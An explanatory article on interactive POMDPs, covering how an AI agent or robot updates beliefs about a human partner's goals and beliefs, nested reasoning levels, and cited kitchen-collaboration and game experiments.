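# Interactive POMDPs: how an AI agent can model a human partner's decisions during joint work

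## Acting with a partner whose mind is hidden

An interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP, is a mathematical model of planning for an agent that shares its surroundings with another decision-maker. The agent, which may be a robot or a software assistant, cannot see everything about the physical world. It also cannot see the goals behind the other party's decisions, or the beliefs about the world and the agent that inform them. An I-POMDP represents all these unknowns with one probability distribution, which the agent updates each time it acts and observes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) introduced the model for artificial agents in general in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. The same problem arises when the other party is a person working with the agent.

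In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) set up a task in which a robot and a person cook a dish together in silence, taking turns with one action each. Only the person knows what the dish is. There are 30 recipes of six kinds: pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothie and parfait. Many of them begin alike. Salad and stew both need cucumber, lettuce, tomato, onion and salt, so when the person fetches a cucumber, the robot can't tell which of the two they are making. It can tell when the vegetables go into a bowl for salad or a pan for stew.

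The robot could wait until then. But a recipe in this kitchen takes 18.7 steps on average, and because the two take turns, a robot that does nothing on its turns roughly doubles the length of the job. The robot could instead act on its early best guess. In one trial on a physical robot, with a researcher playing the cook, the dish was a kale and tomato smoothie. A robot that acted on its guess poured the tomato into the pan instead of the blender, added unneeded lettuce, and took ten extra steps.

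Or the robot could watch and do the arithmetic. It starts with equal probability on every recipe *g* and, after each action by the person, applies Bayes' rule:

new b(g) ∝ P(action | g) × old b(g)

If a partner is equally likely to fetch a cucumber for salad and for stew, seeing them fetch one doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities the robot assigns to the two recipes. The robot can only tell the recipes apart by seeing an action that is more likely under one than the other, and it still has to act on its own turns until then.

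Ghose and colleagues designed their robot to get evidence of the person's recipe sooner. It chose actions that would serve many recipes, such as fetching a spoon, which left the person to take the actions that revealed the recipe. In simulation, the pair took 0.70 extra steps per meal with this robot. They took 11.0 with a robot that watched, updated its probabilities and worked towards the most likely recipe, and 7.02 with one that sought information as fast as possible. The conditions were favourable, though: the robot had the full list of recipes, the cook never changed plan, and the robot's goal predictor had trained on action sequences from the same recipe structures that governed the simulated cook.

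Asking questions also has a drawback, because it interrupts the partner. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps a person who starts with a vague request, such as "something sweet and healthy". The robot may ask a question only when its uncertainty exceeds an interruption penalty, which jumps after each question and then declines. Across 967 simulated meals with no recipe list, a robot that relied only on the person's actions made 11.75 mistakes per meal. The full method made 4.90 without questions, and 4.10 or 3.12 with about two questions, depending on the size of its language model. Those counts exclude the questions themselves, and the penalty was set by a formula, without measuring how much real cooks mind being interrupted.

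A cook's beliefs about the robot can be hidden, as well as the cook's choice of dish. The cook may wrongly believe that the robot has already salted the water, or may leave the glass on the shelf because the robot usually fetches it. Neither kitchen experiment tests this, because the simulated cook takes the next valid step of its recipe without forming beliefs about the robot.

### Planning when part of the world is out of sight

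The standard model of a single decision-maker acting under this sort of ignorance is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi later took the account of POMDPs in Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998) as one of their starting points.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent always sees the exact state of the world. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that gives the reward for each action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) has the same parts, but the agent cannot see the state directly and must infer it from observations that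 may be noisy or incomplete.

| Symbol | Name | In a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, from the set *S* | state | where each ingredient is; whether the covered pot is boiling |
| *a*, from the set *A* | action | fetch, pour, stir, ask |
| T(s, a, s′) | transition function | the chance that turning up the heat brings the pot to the boil by the next step |
| R(s, a) | reward | points for a useful step, a penalty for a wasted one |
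| γ, between 0 and 1 | discount factor | how much a reward counts if it comes later |
| *o*, from the set Ω | observation | what the camera and microphone pick up |
| O(s′, a, o) | observation function | the chance of hearing a bubbling sound if the pot is in fact boiling |
| b(s) | belief | 70% boiling, 30% not |
| π | policy | the rule that picks an action |

The agent tries to maximize its expected discounted reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this total also equals the expected undiscounted reward if the job has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step.

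In an MDP the policy maps states to actions. A POMDP agent cannot use such a rule, because it does not know the state, so its policy maps beliefs to actions. Everything then hangs on keeping the belief up to date. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief in each state s′ is

b′(s′) = β · O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum on the right predicts the new state by spreading the old belief over the states the action might have led to. The factor O corrects this prediction by weighting each state by how likely the agent's latest observation would be in that state. The constant β rescales the results so that they add up to one.

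In a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues, four squares lie in a row, and the third from the left is the goal. The other three look identical. When the agent tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. The agent initially assigns probability 0.333 to each square except the goal, which it assigns 0. It then moves east and does not see the goal.

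- Prediction gives 0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300.
- Correction removes the third entry, since an agent on the goal square would have seen the goal: 0.067, 0.300, 0, 0.300.
- Rescaling gives 0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450.

After the agent moves east once more and again sees no goal, its belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736. It has seen only blank squares, but it is now nearly three-quarters sure that it is at the right-hand end.

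The agent needed only its old belief, its latest action and its latest observation for the second update. It did not have to remember its starting point or its first move. By the Markov assumption, the past affects the future only through the current state, and the belief already contains everything the past reveals about that state. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Two agents with different histories but the same belief therefore have the same prospects and can follow the same policy. An agent can store just the belief, which stays the same size, instead of a list of actions and observations that grows with every step. But the belief is an adequate summary only if T and O describe the world correctly. An agent with a wrong transition function will compute a wrong belief and, if it has kept only that belief, will have no record from which to correct it.

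The same framework lets the agent compare acting with gathering information. Asking the cook a question is an action like any other. It takes a little time or slightly reduces the reward, and it usually produces an informative observation. Under an optimal policy, the agent asks when the answer is worth more than the delay. The talking kitchen uses a hand-built rule for questions in place of that calculation.

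### The partner as noise

None of the symbols in the table stands for a second person. When one turns up anyway, and starts moving the vegetables, the designer of an ordinary POMDP has to put that person's actions somewhere, and the usual place is the transition function. Write aⱼ for the partner's action and p(aⱼ) for a fixed guess at how often the partner takes it. The agent's transition function becomes an average over whatever the partner might do:

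T(s, a, s′) = Σ p(aⱼ) · P(s′ | s, a, aⱼ), summed over the partner's actions aⱼ

The robot's model now treats the person as part of the environment. Suppose that p gives even odds to "into the bowl" and "into the pan", and the cook puts the lettuce in the bowl, then the cucumber, then the tomato. The robot tracks the location of all three without error, but its forecast for the onion is still even odds. The forecast will be the same after a thousand salads, because the update revises the belief b and never changes the transition function T.

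The robot could instead start with two equally likely hypotheses about the cook. A salad-maker would use the bowl 90% of the time, and a stew-maker would use it 10% of the time. After the lettuce goes into the bowl, the robot puts the chance that the cook uses the bowl next at 82%. After the tomato, that chance rises to nearly 90%, the maximum under these hypotheses. The camera supplies the same facts as before, but the robot's model now includes beliefs about the cook that those facts can change.

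A more detailed p helps only to a limited extent. It could depend on the state, so that a cook is more likely to put vegetables in a container that already holds vegetables, but the same p would still apply to every cook on every day.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also point out that old observations quickly lose their value if someone may be rearranging the world at random. The robot saw the salt on the counter two turns ago, but it can't be sure the salt is still there. If it could predict its partner's actions, it would know when an old observation still holds and when to look again.

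An obvious fix is to add the cook's goal to the hidden state. Both kitchen robots do something like this, and it may be enough for many tasks. It works because the goal doesn't change. But the cook's beliefs change with what the cook sees, including the robot. To predict a cook who thinks the water is already salted, the robot has to work out what the cook has observed and what the cook would have concluded from it, which means running the cook's belief update inside its own.

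### Where the framework came from

Game theorists had met this problem decades earlier. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered players who do not know one another's payoffs, such as two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's costs to be, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced this endless sequence with a single probability distribution. He called everything a player privately knows the player's "type" and assumed that nature draws the types from a distribution that all the players know.

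The Recursive Modeling Method, first developed to coordinate robots in a nuclear reactor, limits this sequence of nested models to a finite depth. An agent writes down its own decision as a table of payoffs, then the decision it thinks the other agent faces, then the decision it thinks the other agent ascribes to it. Where its knowledge runs out, it stops and assumes that every action is equally likely. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995), in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, describe two robotic vehicles surveying a hazardous site. One lookout point yields information worth 2 and a higher one yields 4. Both vehicles benefit from whatever either of them learns, but each vehicle's travel reduces only its own payoff. For the first vehicle, the reduction is 1 for going to the lower point and 2 for the higher one. Trees may hide the higher point from the second vehicle,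 and the first assigns a probability of only 0.1 to the second being able to see through them.

The first vehicle starts by working out what the second would do. If the second vehicle does not know about the higher point, its best choice is to stay put. If it does know, it will go there. The first vehicle gives a probability of 0.1 to the second knowing, so it can expect 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 from driving to the lower point, 0.4 from staying put, and 2 from driving to the higher point. It therefore drives to the higher point. The calculation is sensible for a single choice, but it has no step for revising the 0.1 if the second vehicle then sets off uphill.

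Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi joined the nested models to the POMDP. They put models of the other agent, including types in Harsanyi's sense, inside the hidden state, so the belief update covers them too. With no other agent present, the result is an ordinary POMDP. Their agent predicts what the other will do and picks its best response. They chose this approach over the usual solution in game theory, an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others'. A game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium gives no guidance about a partner who doesn't play their part in it. Their agent also doesn't need a joint plan worked out centrally in advance, which team planning models assume but a person who walks into the kitchen won't have.

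An interactive POMDP includes the partner's beliefs and way of making decisions in the hidden state, so the agent can learn about the partner by the same rule it uses to learn about the world. Applying the framework to collaboration with people is demanding because Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi presented it for self-interested agents whose objectives may conflict. A robot and a cook working together have to make the same dish, and the cook may not reason the way the equations describe.

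## What the agent represents about its partner

An I-POMDP agent needs a set of partner models, each of which predicts the cook's next action from what the cook has observed so far. The right model is one part of the hidden state. The agent does not have to assume that the cook is rational, or even that the cook has goals.

For an agent *i* with a partner *j*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define an I-POMDP as a list of six parts:

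I-POMDPᵢ = ⟨ISᵢ, A, Tᵢ, Ωᵢ, Oᵢ, Rᵢ⟩

| Part | What it is | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ | interactive states: every pairing of a physical state with a partner model | the pan is hot, and the cook is making stew and thinks the pan is cold |
| A = Aᵢ × Aⱼ | joint actions: one action by the agent and one by the partner | the robot stirs while the cook chops |
| Tᵢ(s, a, s′) | transition function: the probability of each next physical state after a joint action | the chance that the onions burn if nobody stirs |
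| Ωᵢ | the agent's possible observations | what the camera and microphone pick up |
| Oᵢ(s′, a, o) | observation function: the probability of each observation, given the new physical state and the joint action | the chance of hearing a sizzle when the cook adds the onions |
| Rᵢ(is, a) | reward function: the reward for a joint action in an interactive state | points for a finished dish |

If the kitchen has 200 physical states and the robot considers 30 partner models, there are 6,000 interactive states, and the robot's belief assigns a probability to each. With a second person in the room, every interactive state would contain a model of each person. The reward may depend on the partner model, so a designer could reward the robot for keeping the cook well informed, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expect that it will usually depend only on the physical state. All six parts describe the problem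 from the robot's point of view, and the cook may understand the kitchen differently and have different goals.

A partner model has three parts: the history of what the partner has observed, a function that maps any such history to probabilities for the partner's next action, and an observation function that describes how the world produces the partner's observations. The main restriction is that a computer must be able to compute the function from histories to action probabilities, so the models can describe very different kinds of partner.

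### Planners and creatures of habit

An intentional model ascribes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the partner. Suppose the cook wants to make stew, believes that the stock is in the fridge, and goes to the fridge because that is the quickest way to get it. To write this down, the robot has to specify for the cook everything that a designer would specify for the robot. It needs the cook's possible actions and observations, senses, preferences and understanding of how the kitchen works. It also needs the cook's way of weighing rewards over time, such as a discount factor. Together these make up the cook's frame. The frame plus the cook's current belief is the cook's type, in the sense that Harsanyi gave the word:

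type θⱼ = ⟨belief bⱼ, frame θ̂ⱼ⟩, with θ̂ⱼ = ⟨Aⱼ, Ωⱼ, Tⱼ, Oⱼ, Rⱼ, OCⱼ⟩

OCⱼ stands for the optimality criterion, which is the rule for weighing rewards over time.

Each observation changes the partner's belief but not the frame. Suppose two cooks have identical frames, but only one saw the robot salt the water. The other, who was at the sink, reaches for the salt. A robot that mistook this difference in belief for a difference in frame would conclude that the second cook likes salty food, and might add extra salt to every later dish. Frames can also contain errors. A cook who wrongly thinks that the left-hand knob controls the back burner will turn the wrong knob for sensible reasons, and the robot can represent this error as a mistaken transition function Tⱼ.

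The original definition of rational choice gives equal probability to every action that is optimal for the cook's type and zero to all others, so a single mistake by a human cook would rule out the correct model. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, also describes a softer rule, under which better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible. The type also omits how fast the partner can think and how much they can remember. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that adding such limits would make predictions more accurate and the model more complex.

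A subintentional model contains no beliefs or goals. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give three examples, each of which could describe a person:

- A no-information model gives every action the same probability. It suits a visitor about whom the robot knows nothing.
- Fictitious play assumes that the person chooses each action with a fixed but unknown frequency, which the robot estimates by counting. The robot's starting belief works like a few imaginary observations. If it starts with one imaginary use of the bowl and one of the pan, and then sees the cook use the bowl six times and the pan twice, it predicts the bowl next with probability (6 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 70%. Strictly speaking, this is a whole family of models, one for each possible set of frequencies.
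- A finite-state controller moves between a few internal states according to fixed rules. It could describe a cook who always wipes the board after chopping, whether or not the board is dirty.

A habit and a plan can produce the same behaviour for a long time. Suppose the cook goes to the fridge for stock every day, and then somebody moves the stock to a cupboard. If the cook saw this, the intentional model predicts a walk to the cupboard and the habit model predicts a walk to the fridge. If the cook did not see it, both models predict the fridge, so going there doesn't help the robot tell which model is right. The robot can keep both kinds of model in its set and update the probability of each as it observes the cook. The habit model needs much less computation, because the robot can look up the next action without solving the cook's planning problem.

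### What the agent can neither change nor see

The transition function in the table gives probabilities for the next physical state, and the observation function depends on the physical state and the joint action. Neither takes the partner model as an input. This reflects two assumptions that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make about the autonomy of each party:

- **Model non-manipulability:** an agent's actions do not directly change the partner's model.
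- **Model non-observability:** an agent cannot directly observe the partner's model.

Under the first assumption, the robot can change what the cook believes only by giving the cook something to perceive. This rules out what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call "mind control".

A robot can persuade the cook without breaking this rule, because speaking is one of the robot's actions and hearing is one of the cook's observations. Suppose the robot says that the water already has salt in it, and the cook puts the salt away. The cook's observation function depends on the joint action as well as the physical state, so the cook can hear the robot even if nothing in the kitchen moves. The cook then decides whether to believe the robot, and one who has caught it making mistakes may taste the water first.

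Gmytrasiewicz's communicative I-POMDP adds a set of messages to the original definition. Sending a message is an action that may reduce the sender's reward. It does not change the physical state and affects the calculation only through the listener's belief update. Nonverbal signals can work in the same way. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) models drivers who use such signals while changing lanes to influence another driver's belief, and through it that driver's action.

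A simpler model, from *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (2018), drops both assumptions. Each state pairs the agent's belief with the human's, and the transition function changes the human's belief when the agent shares information. If a robot is 90% sure that the water has salt in it and tells a cook who thought the chance was 20%, the cook's probability becomes 90%. The robot always knows what the cook believes, which simplifies planning, but the rule only fits a listener who believes everything the robot says.

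The first assumption also fixes the partner's frame for the whole interaction. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derive their belief update by giving zero probability to any change of frame. A robot that teaches the cook to fillet a fish adds to the cook's possible actions, and one that talks the cook out of liking salad changes the cook's preferences. The basic definition doesn't allow either change. It also doesn't allow a cook represented by an intentional model to abandon the stew halfway through because they have come to prefer salad.

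Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi suggest working around this assumption by putting anything that affects the partner's senses into the physical state. The state can include whether the light is on, for example, and the cook's observation function can specify poorer vision in the dark. The robot can then impair the cook's vision by switching off the light, without altering the function. A designer could treat the cook's current choice of dish the same way, as a hidden variable in the physical state with a small chance of changing at each step. Gmytrasiewicz also notes that one can relax the assumption itself to cover an agent that disables another's sensors or limbs.

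The second assumption is hardest to apply when a person announces a plan. If the cook says "I'm making stew", the robot has evidence about the cook's model but still hasn't observed it directly. The cook's type affects how likely the cook is to say this, just as it affects how likely the cook is to fetch a pan. If stew-makers say that sentence 19 times as often as salad-makers, a robot that started at even odds is now 95% sure of stew. The remaining 5% allows for the chance that the cook misspoke or was joking. Pointing at a pan gives the robot the same kind of evidence, and so can silence, if a cook with a different plan would have spoken up.

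Gmytrasiewicz has the listener judge separately how well a speaker's belief matches the world and how well the message reflects that belief. In his example, a friend in Palo Alto reports that it is 45°F outside, when the listener expected about 60. The friend may be sincere but misinformed by a weather app set to Chicago, or may be playing a prank. To judge sincerity, Gmytrasiewicz treats the speaker as a planner who is sincere when sincerity serves the speaker's goals. It usually does when two people want the same stew, so in joint work the more common worry is that the speaker is mistaken.

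### Building the levels from the bottom

If each party's type includes beliefs about the other's type, the result is an endless sequence of beliefs about beliefs, the same problem Harsanyi faced. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build a usable version of the model by starting with agents that do not think about anyone else and adding one layer of beliefs at a time.

- **Level 0:** the agent has beliefs about the physical world only. It treats the other party's actions as noise, as in an ordinary POMDP.
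- **Level 1:** the agent has beliefs about the physical world and about which level-0 or subintentional model describes its partner.
- **Level 2:** the agent can also consider level-1 partners, who have their own beliefs about the agent. This is where second-order beliefs first appear.

In symbols, ISᵢ,₀ = S, and for every higher level *l*, ISᵢ,ₗ = S × Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁. The set Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁ contains models of the partner up to level *l* − 1. A level-2 robot can therefore be unsure whether the cook is thinking about the robot. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) simplifies this by considering only partners exactly one level below the agent.

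Even a level-1 belief can represent that the partner probably knows something the agent doesn't, because it assigns probabilities to pairs of a physical state and a partner's belief. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz describe an agent that doesn't know which of two doors hides a tiger but believes that the other agent probably does. Similarly, a kitchen robot could be unsure whether the cooking water is salted but believe that the cook probably knows. Suppose it assigns 45% to "there is salt in the water and the cook thinks so", 45% to "there is no salt and the cook thinks so", and 5% to each of the two cases in which the cook is wrong. The robot then gives even odds that the water is salted. If the cook adds salt only when the cook thinks there is none, seeing the cook reach for the salt makes the robot 90% sure that the water had none. A robot that assigned 25% to each of the four cases would learn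 nothing about the water from the same movement.

A cook might leave a glass on the shelf because the robot usually fetches it. A level-1 robot models the cook as level 0, with no beliefs about the robot, so it can represent the cook's expectation only as a regularity in the environment: glasses tend to arrive on the counter. It cannot model a cook who sees the robot forget the glass twice, concludes that the robot is unreliable and gets up to fetch it. Only a robot at level 2 or above can do so, because it models the cook as having beliefs about the robot that can change.

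Some problems need several layers, such as the puzzle Cheryl's Birthday, which Gmytrasiewicz cites. Cheryl lists ten possible dates: 15, 16 and 19 May, 17 and 18 June, 14 and 16 July, and 14, 15 and 17 August. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says he doesn't know the date but knows that Bernard doesn't either. The 18th and 19th each appear only once, so Albert can be sure of this only if his month contains neither, which rules out May and June. Bernard says he now knows the date. That rules out the 14th, which appears in both remaining months. Albert then says he knows it too, so his month must have only one date left, and the birthday is 16 July.

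To solve the Cheryl's birthday puzzle, the listener has to model what Albert believes about Bernard's beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz points out that nobody would have needed these nested models if Cheryl had announced her birthday. Similarly, a robot helping a cook can avoid nested modeling if the cook says they are making stew.

It is less settled how a level-0 agent, at the bottom of the hierarchy, should interpret messages. It has no model of a speaker, so it cannot judge whether the speaker is sincere. Gmytrasiewicz proposes that it take messages literally and mix them into its belief with a fixed weight. With a weight of one half, a cook who thought there was a 20% chance that the salt was in a particular place, and then heard that it was certainly there, would move to 60%. He acknowledges that this is not a Bayesian update. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for literal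 POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, later proposed a Bayesian procedure that runs alongside the usual POMDP update.

### Why the levels have to stop

Each added layer makes beliefs harder to write down. A level-0 belief over 200 physical states takes 199 numbers, since the last follows from the rest. At level 1, for each combination of physical state and partner frame, the agent needs a curve showing how likely the partner is to hold each possible belief. At level 2 it needs a probability distribution over such curves. A curve can have any shape, so there is no limit to how many numbers it may take to describe. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove that a general belief at level 2 or above cannot assign a probability to every lower-level belief it is supposed to cover. Designers avoid the problem by limiting the curves to a family with a fixed number of parameters. They can also give the agent a short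 list of partner models.

With infinitely many layers of nested models, the robot would have to simulate the cook simulating the robot simulating the cook, and so on. The simulation would never reach a bottom layer, so it could never return a prediction. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude that the exact belief and the best action are computable only in the limit, through approximations that never finish.

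Self-reference also limits what the robot can model. Suppose the robot had a program that could correctly predict any partner. A partner could run the same program on itself and then do something else, so the program would be wrong about that partner. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this limit to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to the halting problem, in which no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. Few cooks would deliberately defy a prediction, but the argument shows that no robot's set of models can cover every possible partner. In special cases, game theorists can solve infinitely nested models by finding an equilibrium. Gmytrasiewicz notes that these models assume common knowledge of everyone's beliefs, preferences and rationality, which some theorists argue cannot be achieved in practice.

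The agent reasons only to some finite level, so it cannot represent a partner at that level or above. If it meets one, its belief update will still favour whichever of its wrong models fits best. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated how a deeper thinker can exploit this in a 12-round game. In each round, a sender proposed how to split one unit of money and a receiver accepted or rejected the offer. If the receiver rejected it, both got nothing. The receiver, at level 1 in the original numbering, considered senders who made random offers and two kinds of self-interested sender, none of whom modelled the receiver.

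A level-2 sender opened with a generous offer. The kinds of self-interested sender that the receiver knew about would rarely do this, so the receiver concluded that the offers were random. Rejecting a random offer cannot produce a better one, so the receiver's best policy was to accept every offer. The sender then cut its offers sharply, but the receiver still believed they were random, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. Depending on its preferences, the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

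Alon and colleagues gave the receiver a partial defence. The receiver checks whether the behaviour it observes matches its models' predictions. If not, it stops relying on those models and plays defensively, for instance by quitting the game. It can do this without working out what the sender is trying to do.

A cook has little reason to deceive a robot that is helping to make dinner. Alon and colleagues point out that when two agents share a goal, influencing the other's beliefs usually means revealing information. In joint work, the robot is more likely to miss a hint than to be deceived. A cook who holds up a pan so that the robot will infer "stew" is reasoning at level 2 about a level-1 robot, which has no model of such a cook. The robot may still guess stew, because pans go with stew, but it cannot recognise that the cook held up the pan for its benefit, so it may treat a deliberate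 signal as weak evidence.

### The same number for different levels

Studies differ in how they count levels. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, follow the original numbering. They train agents for a cooking game in which two players have to settle on the same recipe. Their level-0 players are scripts that each specialise in one recipe and take the shortest path to the next ingredient. A level-1 player learns by playing with those scripts, and a level-2 player learns by playing with level-1 players. The learned players use a neural network to summarise the history of the interaction, rather than calculating explicit beliefs about their partners.

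*Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) draws on the theory of strategic games, in which a level-0 player acts at random and a level-1 player chooses the best response to random play. The I-POMDP literature gives the random player no level, so an I-POMDP agent that treats its partner as uniform random noise is level 0 rather than level 1.

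Seow and colleagues' agents play a game in which a medic and a firefighter choose which rooms of a burning building to search. The agents learn from instances, or stored records of past choices and their payoffs. The "level 1" learner, IBL-L1, links payoffs to its own choices and ignores its partner's. The "level 2" learner, IBL-L2, predicts which room an IBL-L1 partner will choose and picks its own room accordingly. Alon and colleagues start their levels lower, counting "depth of mentalising" (DoM) from −1.

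| Study | Does not model its partner | Models a partner who does not model it | Models a partner who models it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi | level 0 | level 1 | level 2 |
| Biswas and colleagues | level 0 (scripted) | level 1 | level 2 |
| Seow and colleagues | IBL-L1 | IBL-L2 | none |
| Alon and colleagues | DoM(−1) | DoM(0) | DoM(1) |

The "level 2" agent that Seow and colleagues paired with people is therefore closest to the level-1 player of Biswas and colleagues. It predicts what a person will do but does not represent what that person expects from it.

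## Updating the partner model and choosing an action

After each step of the joint work, an I-POMDP agent revises its belief about the world and its partner, then works out which of its own actions has the highest expected reward under that belief. An ordinary POMDP agent also updates its belief and chooses an action this way, but an I-POMDP agent must also revise its estimate of what its partner believes.

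### The belief update

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derive the update from Bayes' rule. For a partner with an intentional model, the new probability of a physical state s′ together with a partner type θ′ⱼ is

b′ᵢ(s′, θ′ⱼ) = β · Σ bᵢ(s, θⱼ) · Σ P(aⱼ | θⱼ) · Tᵢ(s, a, s′) · Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) · Σ Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) · τ(bⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ, b′ⱼ)

The first sum runs over all earlier interactive states in which the partner had the same frame. The second runs over the actions the partner may have taken, and the third over what the partner may have observed. The letter *a* without a subscript stands for both parties' actions together.

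Suppose the robot has just salted the water, with its back to the cook. It can work through the formula in six steps:

1. **Predict the partner's action from each model, P(aⱼ | θⱼ).** A cook who thinks the water still needs salt will reach for the salt. A cook who thinks somebody has already added it will start on the onions. To find this out, the robot has to solve the cook's planning problem for every type it considers.
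2. **Predict the new state of the world, Tᵢ.** If the cook reached for the salt, the water may now be too salty. If not, there are chopped onions on the board.
3. **Weigh each case by the agent's own observation, Oᵢ.** The robot hears chopping, which is likely if the cook went for the onions and unlikely otherwise. It doesn't need to see the cook act, because it can infer the action from its effects.
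4. **Imagine what the partner observed, Oⱼ.** A cook facing the stove probably saw the robot's new position by the pot, and a cook at the sink probably didn't.
5. **Update the partner's belief inside the model, τ.** This term is 1 if a cook who believed bⱼ, did aⱼ and observed oⱼ would now believe b′ⱼ, and 0 if not.
6. **Normalise, β.** The robot rescales the results, as in a POMDP.

The formula assumes that the partner chooses an action from their own model alone, without knowing what the agent is doing in the same step. If the robot calls out a warning while the cook is already pouring, the cook can only react at the next step.

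Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a game in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Each agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. An agent can also hear a door creak if the other agent opens it. The first agent doesn't know where the tiger is, and knows that the second doesn't know either. It listens and hears a growl from the left but no creak.

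Listening is the second agent's best action, so the first agent predicts that it listened. That leaves four cases, depending on where the tiger is and which growl the second agent heard. If the tiger is on the left, the probability that the first agent would hear a growl from the left and no creak is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, where 0.9 is the chance of hearing no creak when nobody opens a door. If the tiger is on the right, the probability is 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135.

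| Tiger | Second agent heard | After prediction | After weighting | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | growl on the left | 0.425 | 0.325 | 0.7225 |
| left | growl on the right | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.1275 |
| right | growl on the left | 0.075 | 0.010 | 0.0225 |
| right | growl on the right | 0.425 | 0.057 | 0.1275 |

The first agent is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, as it would be if it were playing alone. Adding the first and third rows gives a probability of 0.745 that the second agent heard a growl on the left and now also thinks the tiger is more likely to be there. The first agent has no direct evidence of what the second heard, but it can infer this because both were listening to the same tiger.

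If both agents listen again and the first hears the same thing, the same arithmetic gives a 70% chance that the second agent has heard two growls on the left. The second agent would then be more than 95% sure that the tiger is behind the left-hand door. The prize is worth 10, the tiger −100 and listening −1, so with one step left, opening a door is better than listening if the agent is more than 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other door. The first agent should therefore expect the second to open the right-hand door.

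Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz group the same factors into two stages, prediction and correction, and put the partner's imagined observations in the first. The factors are multiplied together, so their order doesn't affect the result. A subintentional model has no belief to revise, so the agent only adds the imagined observation to the partner's history.

Nesting enters the calculation in the fifth step. A level-1 robot models a level-0 cook, so it runs an ordinary POMDP update on the cook's behalf. A level-2 robot models a cook who runs their own I-POMDP update, which contains a POMDP update for the robot. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz considered turning the whole problem into a single large POMDP that existing software could solve, but concluded that this isn't straightforward because the transition function would have to contain the partner's belief updates and the solutions to the partner's planning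 problems. They instead approximate the update with a sample of weighted guesses.

The calculation is much shorter if every agent can observe everything. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) makes this assumption when it predicts the other agent's behavior using nested MDPs. These contain no beliefs about the physical state, so the fourth and fifth steps are unnecessary.

### The value of an action

Once it has a belief, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected total reward:

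U(bᵢ) = max over aᵢ of [ Σ bᵢ(s, mⱼ) · ERᵢ(s, mⱼ, aᵢ) + γ · Σ P(oᵢ | aᵢ, bᵢ) · U(b′ᵢ) ]

The first sum is the reward the agent expects right away. The agent doesn't know what the partner will do in the same step, so it averages over the partner's possible actions:

ERᵢ(s, mⱼ, aᵢ) = Σ Rᵢ(s, mⱼ, aᵢ, aⱼ) · P(aⱼ | mⱼ)

The second sum is the expected value of everything that comes later. For each observation that might follow the action, the agent works out its updated belief b′ᵢ and the value of holding that belief. An action can therefore be worth taking for what it reveals, or for how it changes the partner's behaviour, even if it brings no immediate reward.

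Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this agent with one that treats the other player in the tiger game as noise. The comparison agent always assumes that the other player will open each door with probability 0.1 and listen with probability 0.8, which is a fair summary when nothing is known about that player's beliefs. With one step left, the two methods give the same expected reward because the agent has no time to use anything it might learn.

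With two steps left, the I-POMDP agent expects more reward than an agent that treats the other agent's actions as fixed noise. This is because the I-POMDP agent knows that the other agent will behave differently on its last turn. With three steps left, it also gains from tracking the other agent's beliefs. For example, after hearing a growl on the left and no creak, it puts the probability that the other agent will listen again at 0.966, while the noise agent still assumes 0.8.

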